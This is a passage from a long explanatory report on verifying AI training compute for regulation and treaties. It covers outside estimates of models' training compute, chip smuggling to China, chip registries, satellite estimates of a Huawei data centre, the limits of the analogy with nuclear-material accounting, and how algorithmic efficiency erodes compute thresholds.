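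Policymakers nevertheless depend on outside estimates to plan. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. If the estimates of existing models are too high, these forecasts are likely to be too high as well.

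### What Kaplan disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates, which had typically been too high, with a developer's own statement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Kaplan attributes the models' efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

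Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his figures for the Claude Opus 4 series within days. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he explained that he had estimated the initial training at 3 × 10²⁶ operations by assuming about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 tokens of training data per active parameter. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. The usual formula reproduces his earlier estimate and gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations for the new assumptions, about a quarter as many.

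Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained the models with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and that its chips achieved lower utilisation than he had supposed. He can't tell which of these assumptions was wrong, because Kaplan's statement only sets an upper limit on the total, and several combinations would fit under it.

If Anthropic had declared 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations for such a model, an inspector who trusted the earlier estimate would have wrongly concluded that about 2.3 × 10²⁶ were missing. The shortages on paper at PUREX arose in much the same way. The cause may be similar too, if outsiders fitted their assumptions to older models and Anthropic's methods then improved.

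That reading depends on Kaplan's statement being true, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of it. The company may have an interest in a low figure, since California's law does not count a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. But the statement could embarrass Anthropic if its planned outside evaluators found it to be false, and Nesov fit it fairly easily to what he knew about the models' prices.

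The statement is also much less specific than a regulator would need. It covers "most" models without giving a total for any of them, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. An official would still need to know whether it includes the computation used to generate synthetic data with other models, which the Commission counts and the text of SB 53 does not mention. If a job log showed 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for generating its data, the total would exceed 10²⁶ only under a rule that counted data generation.

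## 2022 to 2026: finding undeclared chips and data centres

Compute accounting covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, just as the IAEA checked only declared material in Iraq before 1991. Even a small omission could matter, because about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in 90 days. At their rated 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 2.3 megawatts. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time would take ten times as many chips and as much power.

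Researchers and governments have six main kinds of evidence to work with:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it could miss | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Roughly how many chips exist | Hundreds of thousands of chips, if outsiders do the counting | Yes, by researchers |
| Export licences and customs data | What governments approved, and what crossed a border | Anything that moves on after delivery | Yes |
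| Registries and location checks | Where each registered chip is | Chips that nobody registered | Mostly proposals |
| Satellite images | Buildings and their cooling equipment | Sites of a few megawatts | Yes, by researchers |
| Power supply | The most computing a site could run | Sites of a few megawatts, among many other users | Yes, mainly estimated from cooling |
| People who come forward | Whatever they have seen | A site of any size, if nobody talks | Yes, and a bill would add rewards |

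### Counting chips at the source

Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and hidden sites may be hard to find. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, from declarations and visits or by monitoring chip factories. They would then use cameras or location checks to confirm that the chips stayed there.

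For now, outsiders estimate the number of chips from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, then uses the company's remarks to investors to divide the sales between chip types, because Nvidia does not consistently publish that breakdown. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That revenue would correspond to 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000 or 4.1 million at $25,000, so a $5,000 error in the average price could change the estimate by nearly 700,000 chips.

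Bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the quantities smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its inventory of who owns the world's AI chips, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". The mistake had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, usually compared at 8-bit speed.) The error was larger than Epoch's best estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled to China.

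Manufacturers should be able to count chips much more accurately. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, and the IAEA expects an inventory difference of zero for separate items. Tracking chips after the first sale is harder.

### Chips that go missing after the sale

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. An export licence shows what officials approved, but not where a server is six months after delivery. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US government had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, to make sure the servers reached their stated destination.

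Customs records allow a test much like the one between Hanford and Los Alamos, because the sender and the receiver each record a figure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in known smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the figures can show little more than that, because two customs services may classify the same goods differently and a trade total does not identify the chips.

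The chip count at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of imports. As with plutonium, this gap cannot show where the missing chips went. Nvidia has not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), but Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

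The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that was redirecting them to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers arrived there, in April and May 2025.

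The research group C4ADS searched six months of government records and trade data for diverted chips, and counted only those the documents explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume (C4ADS, 2026).

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he expressed regret and said smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated"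 supply chain. The admission is somewhat credible because Nvidia had little to gain from it. It establishes that smuggling happens, but an inspector would also need to know how much is smuggled.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public study, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and a third of China's. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 200 training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

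The researchers calculated the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The researchers reduced this figure because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases.

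The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total is 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, which is the researchers' central value. At their limits of 10% and 80%, the total is 1.3 million and about 160,000 respectively. Nobody has measured the true rate, and the researchers chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

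The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiply the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, probably between about 200 and 12,000 a year. They add a share for buyers who did not use a dealer. This method follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

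| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

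These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's two methods also share some cases and rely heavily on the same journalism. Epoch AI's researchers point out that averaging the two results narrows the range, but if both are wrong for the same reason, the true uncertainty is wider than the combined figure suggests.

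All the estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use remotely. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Export rules generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions. An inventory could therefore record every chip's location correctly without showing an inspector who was training a model on it.

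### Registries and location checks

A registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, with a documented chain of custody for every chip and identity checks on buyers. The paper presents this as a design for governments to build and does not assume that the political will exists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also argues for identity checks, because without them the US government cannot know how China is using its compute.

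Location checks would keep such a registry up to date. In the most technical version, a chip replies to messages from servers in known places, and the servers time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This is precise enough to distinguish some countries but not to find a building. The check also depends on a secret key inside the chip to prove that the right chip is answering. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the key.

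The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and could choose between location signals, inspections and statements from companies.

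Those options differ greatly in strength. A company's statement is another declaration, so it does little to show that the company has declared everything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's text for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Shavit's sampling scheme for chips relied on surprise for the same reason.

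The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately said they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

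By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval on 3 December was the last the leaders needed, and they expected to publish the text within days.

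Even if it passes, the law will not add location checks to chips that customers already own. Those chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, today's chips would make up 30% of capacity in a year and 9% in two. But the number of unregistered chips would fall only as they wore out or their owners registered them, and a few thousand are enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

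### Measuring Horinger from above

Plutonium separation released krypton-85, which analysts could detect from far away. A data centre mainly releases heat, as many other buildings do, so outsiders look for its cooling equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used this method to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a longer entry in a public directory, gives some of the intermediate figures.

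| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the cooling | Type, size and number of cooling units in the images | Enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings |
| Allow for empty racks | A reported occupancy of about 76% in the area | About 216 megawatts |
| Exclude idle buildings | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | 170 megawatts in three buildings |
| Identify the chips | Estimated Huawei sales four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs |
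| Convert to H100s | A 910C is about 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 |

The images let the researchers rule out a whole section of the site. The northern buildings look almost identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. The researchers could also tell when some buildings began operating. For example, one image showed coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning.

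Cooling equipment shows how much power a building can use, but not which chips are inside. The last two steps rely on Huawei's sales figures and on the assumption that the company filled the buildings with its own chips. If an H100 needed 1,400 watts in all, twice its rated power, 170 megawatts would run about 121,000 of them, about 50% more than the central estimate. As a partial check, the researchers compared the result with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs available, which they considered plausible. But this check is not independent, because they had also used the sales figures to identify the chips.

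The site could clearly support a large training run anywhere in the fourfold range. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days by the central estimate, 80 by the lowest and 21 by the highest. The range matters more to an inspector trying to balance China's chip accounts, who would have an uncertainty of about 100,000 H100-equivalents from this site alone.

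Horinger was also easy to find. Officials held a ceremony when work began, the local government announced the completion of a building, and Huawei published information about the servers. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can measure a known site than that they can discover a secret one. Smaller sites would be much harder to find. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. A site with 3,200 H100s would draw 2.3 megawatts, about a ten-thousandth of the mapped capacity. A power company might notice a customer of that size, but many ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

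### People who know

A hidden site of any size needs people to supply, install and run the machines. Scher and Thiergart considered whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective because they have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. A single witness can also reveal past shipments that inspectors can no longer intercept.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a whistleblower incentive programme at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the Senate had passed it unanimously in May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists its latest step as "held at the desk", so it was not yet law. An American reward will probably do more to expose smuggling through Singapore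 or California than to expose a state project inside China, where a witness would take a much greater risk, and inspectors cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is hidden.

### Could anyone make a full inventory?

The case for a full inventory is that few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments that had the records of a handful of manufacturers would know about nearly all new chips. Nvidia dominates, and China's industry is much smaller. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a 25th as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

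Even a small share of the world's chips is a large number. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. That is close to the central estimate for smuggled chips, and both are far above the 3,200 needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations. American export records do not cover Huawei's chips, so an inventory would need China's cooperation.

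Small gaps matter more when training can be spread across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s can perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to exceed the EU's threshold. Seven such groups could exceed California's if they worked together without losing efficiency.

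The inventory therefore has to be more complete if governments want to rule out smaller runs. At the end of 2025 the world had very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, inspectors could miss at most about 0.016% of them. For a run of 10²⁷ operations in the same period, they could miss up to about 1.6%. The smuggled chips alone probably exceed both limits, so no current inventory would be complete enough to rule out either run.

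Inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁷ operations if manufacturers open their records, China takes part and most of the smuggled chips are found. Completing such a run in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw 225 megawatts, more than Horinger's three working buildings, and a single site of that size should be visible from above. A government that divided the work among sites of 5,000 chips would need more than 60 sites, and many more people would have to keep the secret. A run near the EU's threshold would need only one small site, which none of the published methods could reliably find.

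## 2023 to 2026: where the fissile-material analogy fails

Small data centres are hard to find, as were the hidden nuclear plants that inspectors missed in Iraq. Compute and bomb material are alike in this respect but differ in others, and some of the differences would cause problems even for an inspector who knew where every chip was.

### Training as enrichment

The fullest published comparison, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), uses uranium instead of plutonium. The paper compares two chains of production. In the first, miners dig up uranium ore, mills refine it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 until the product can be used in a reactor or, with further enrichment, a bomb. In the second, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to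 train a model that may fall below or above some level of capability. Every step in both chains is slow, difficult and expensive, so governments can monitor production at several points.

The nuclear supply chain has been monitored for decades through accounts, inspections, export controls and serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues think this system has helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons and prevent nuclear terrorism, and suggest that a similar system could track chips from the factory to the data centre.

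Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how well verification had worked in practice for non-proliferation treaties, treaties limiting the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. For each kind of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed secret programmes. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that states had already managed.

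Baker makes clear that the IAEA's record is more limited than it sounds. The agency's strongest system has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Others reject the comparison outright. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, observes that critics often do so at the level of whole organisations, citing differences in the technology, in enforcement or in the role of states. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The paper instead goes through 24 of the agency's tools one at a time and asks how complex an AI version would be, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would want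 it and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of news, research and trade items that updates twice a day | A public database of model releases, research and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states send more than they owe | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of compute use | Medium, because developers would have to be willing |
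| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no central body can demand it |

The hardware list, the tool closest to Hanford's accounts, has the lowest rating. The IAEA uses inventory listings directly in calculating the material balance, whereas an inspector can use a database of public reports to raise questions but seldom to answer them. Still, the low rating reflects a missing institution, since Krawec considers the hardware list conceptually sound and a data-centre operator could presumably write one without much trouble.

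A hardware list for AI would also give only machines, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a note, whereas the nuclear list gives the type, quantity, location and form of the material. A chip resembles a centrifuge because it is where the work happens, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The equivalent at Hanford would be for the inspector to have a list of the piles but not of the uranium slugs irradiated in them.

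### An operation leaves nothing to weigh

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 998 grams of a kilogram that Hanford made in 1945 still exist, unless someone has used it. Hanford's staff could therefore still find overlooked plutonium in their glove boxes in 1977. An inspector who finds a million unexplained chip-hours in last spring's records has no comparable material to look for. Inspectors can also estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made by analyzing its graphite, but chips have no known equivalent.

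An operation is more like a nuclear test explosion than like plutonium, because an operation and an explosion are both events. Baker describes the network that monitors nuclear tests, which will have 300 stations when complete. Its sensors pick up acoustic waves and particles in the air, and they detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The sensors were already running when the explosions happened, so nobody had to find the bomb material.

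A training run lasts much longer than a nuclear explosion but gives off no such distinctive signal, so the sensors would have to be at the data centre. Meters, snapshots and network monitors of the kind researchers have proposed could record the chips' activity as it happened, which would work well at a monitored site. At an unmonitored site, an inspector who arrived a year later might find the chips but still not learn what they had been used for.

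The inspector could at least work out what the chips could do. Nuclear inspectors make a similar estimate for enrichment plants, whose capacity largely determines a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in just under three days, and one of 10²⁶ in 29 days.

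Quarterly visits would be of little use against a three-day training run. An enrichment plant's operator has to supply uranium and may have to rearrange the equipment, whereas a data centre's operator can switch from serving customers to training by changing the software. An inspector who knows the capacity of a large site learns mostly that someone needs to watch it continuously.

### What a finished model reveals

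Hanford could eventually check its plutonium estimates by measurement, because the separation plant dissolved the fuel and recovered the plutonium in it. Plutonium's mix of isotopes also gives some evidence of its history, which is how the IAEA found that North Korea's declaration was false.

An inspector looking for such evidence in AI would naturally start with the trained model, whose parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file. The usual formula for training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and a factor of six, and the size of the file does not reveal the number of tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, uses the same formula and notes that past studies have put the factor anywhere between 5 and 8. With a factor of six, training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations on 1.5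 trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion, though both runs produce files of the same size.

Researchers who need to know how much compute was used to train someone else's model therefore look for records. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which compares models trained on brain scans, uses the developer's own running count of operations if there is one. Otherwise it multiplies the compute used per training example by the number of examples in a batch and the number of training steps. The study ranks data saved with the model above published code and papers, and does not estimate compute from the parameter count alone.

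A model's parameter count is not enough to estimate its training compute. Two versions of the BrainLM model have 13 million and 111 million parameters, a ratio of less than nine, but their training took 8.35 × 10¹⁷ and 2.07 × 10²⁰ operations, a ratio of nearly 250. An inspector who scaled up the first total by parameter count would have estimated the second at about a thirtieth of its real value.

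These reconstructions are sensible for scientists comparing published models, but they rely on what the developer recorded. A dishonest developer could change the step count saved with a model as easily as the one in a paper. Neither study derives the total from the weights alone. Someone may yet find a trace in the weights that makes this possible, but inspectors can't count on it.

Sometimes outsiders have no finished model to examine. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes Anthropic charts that include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. Because Los Alamos had the plutonium shipments it received, it could complain when one was short, but an auditor would need the developer to grant access to an internal model.

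### Where chips are easier to check

If the records can't be checked against the model, they have to be harder to fake than Hanford's were. Computing has advantages here, starting with the chips.

Chips can be counted exactly, whereas Hanford's plutonium accounts would have contained measurement error however carefully they were kept. If a warehouse should contain 5,300 chips, a count can show whether any are missing. In this respect chips are more like missiles than like plutonium, and the missile treaties are an encouraging precedent. According to Baker, American and Russian inspectors checked each other's declarations mostly by counting and by measuring lengths, on between 10 and 28 inspections a year. They visited only declared sites, and the search for secret ones relied on satellites and other intelligence. A chip treaty would have to cover far more items, but it would use a similar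 method.

The chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company carries out some steps in chip production. Baker notes, however, that the main uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and that states generally worried most about inspection of the stages in which they led. The few countries that host the critical chip factories may object to inspection for the same reason, and no other country could easily take their place in the verification scheme.

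Inspectors can also walk between the racks of a working data centre and read serial numbers. At Hanford, staff left material still in process out of their 1946 inventory, and much of it was too radioactive to approach. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect at borders because they emit no radiation.

A developer can record its computation in a way that makes later changes detectable. When the Department of Energy's plutonium history adjusted old production figures, the original discrepancies disappeared from the tables. If a developer hands over a hash of each day's log as it closes, it can still correct the log later, but anyone with the hash can tell that the log has changed. The hash doesn't show whether the original log was accurate.

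Inspectors can repeat a stretch of AI training from the developer's records, which is why Shavit and later researchers could propose re-running samples of declared work. Nobody could do this at Hanford. Chemists from Hanford and Los Alamos could measure the same plutonium twice, but irradiation had permanently changed the slugs, so no operator could irradiate them again from the start to check whether the recorded irradiation really produced the calculated amount of plutonium.

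Missing chips also become less of a problem over time because they eventually wear out, whereas a kilogram of plutonium that went missing in 1955 is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was then.

### A copy leaves no gap in the accounts

Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kg short, and a better instrument could find the loss even if the plant's measurements are too imprecise to show it. Copying a model's weights creates no such shortfall. The developer still has the model, and every chip-hour is still explained, so the compute accounts balance.

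Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill about 810 gigabytes, which a connection running at 10 gigabits a second can transfer in 11 minutes. The recipient can then generate a billion tokens, enough text for thousands of books, with roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/47,000 of the number Meta used to train the model.

Meta published these weights deliberately. This poses a different problem for the analogy than theft does, because the developer has broken no rule about compute and may have declared every operation.

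Nuclear secrets are also easy to copy, but Sastry and colleagues explain that this has mattered less because history suggests a bomb design is often not enough without uranium or plutonium, which its owner still has to obtain. By contrast, someone with moderate expertise could use published model weights without repeating the enormous computation that produced them. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit on the comparison, and as a reason to invest in security and act before very capable weights are widely available.

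Chip accounting would still be somewhat useful after a model leaked, because anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies or train a stronger successor would need a lot of hardware. Network monitoring might also show that an unusually large file had left the building. But neither would recover the file. Whoever held it could make another copy with only more disk space, whereas a plutonium thief would need another few kilograms to make a second bomb.

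### A requirement that keeps falling

Bomb designers can economise on plutonium, but a chain reaction needs a minimum mass, so the IAEA can build its system around a figure of 8 kg. A compute threshold has no such physical minimum behind it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that these savings come from better data as well as better algorithms, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a little misleading.

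Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of the decline. They first combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed this relation:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families that shared a training recipe. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. They then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models, excluding those trained on other models' outputs, and got 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

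The estimates are very uncertain, with the yearly factor ranging from 1, meaning no progress, to 50 across the three families. The highest estimates came from Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious but had no strong reason to leave out.

Other estimates differ. An earlier study, also led by Ho, covered 2012 to 2023 and found about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. According to a reply to its LessWrong version, two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers supposedly made up for inefficient methods with more compute, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. The objection is a good reason not to use 60 as a general rate. A regulator might still care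 about the higher figures, because what matters for a threshold is how soon others can catch up with a leading model, even one trained wastefully.

The table applies several of these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the work in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after two years | H100s |
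|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, lowest | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3-fold | Earlier study led by Ho | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lowest | 3.9 × 10²² | 13 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, highest | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The bottom row is unreliable as a forecast because Ho and colleagues assume that the rate is the same at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. Even the central row's rate, six-fold a year, is serious. At that rate, the plutonium needed for a bomb would have fallen from 8 kg to 220 grams in two years, and every inventory difference of a few hundred grams would have become a potential emergency.

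If a government leaves its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, two years later a developer can stay just under it and train a model that would previously have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶. On Ho and colleagues' scale, this is a gain of about 0.6, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The uncounted cluster of 3,200 chips also becomes more dangerous, even if nobody adds chips to it.

A government could lower the threshold instead. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year, and Baker suggests updating thresholds as efficiency improves. But to keep pace with the central estimate, the threshold would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Many more developers would have to report, and to rule out a hidden run, inspectors would have to account for all but about 90 of the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues also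 advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, but after a few years of rapid progress, governments could not follow both pieces of advice.

One serious reply is that researchers need compute to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this into its forecasts, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If this is right, a limit on compute would help keep its own threshold from becoming outdated. But the model assumes that software cannot keep improving itself without more hardware, and a regulator would worry most about the case where it can. The reply also supports a limit on a company's total compute better than a limit on single runs, because a company limited only on single runs could still test new methods in thousands of small experiments.

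Kaplan had disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On LessWrong in December 2026, backslashN argued that this was very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example was Plan A, a proposal that would have developers publish their advances in training methods and assumes that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters suffice, publication would help people training on unmonitored clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed, for illustration, that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods from 2026 had made training three times as efficient. Matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations, which requires more than 30,000 H100s for 90 days.

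Both could be right at different times. If the largest hidden cluster can do a hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model requires, the delay before it catches up is:

**years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)**

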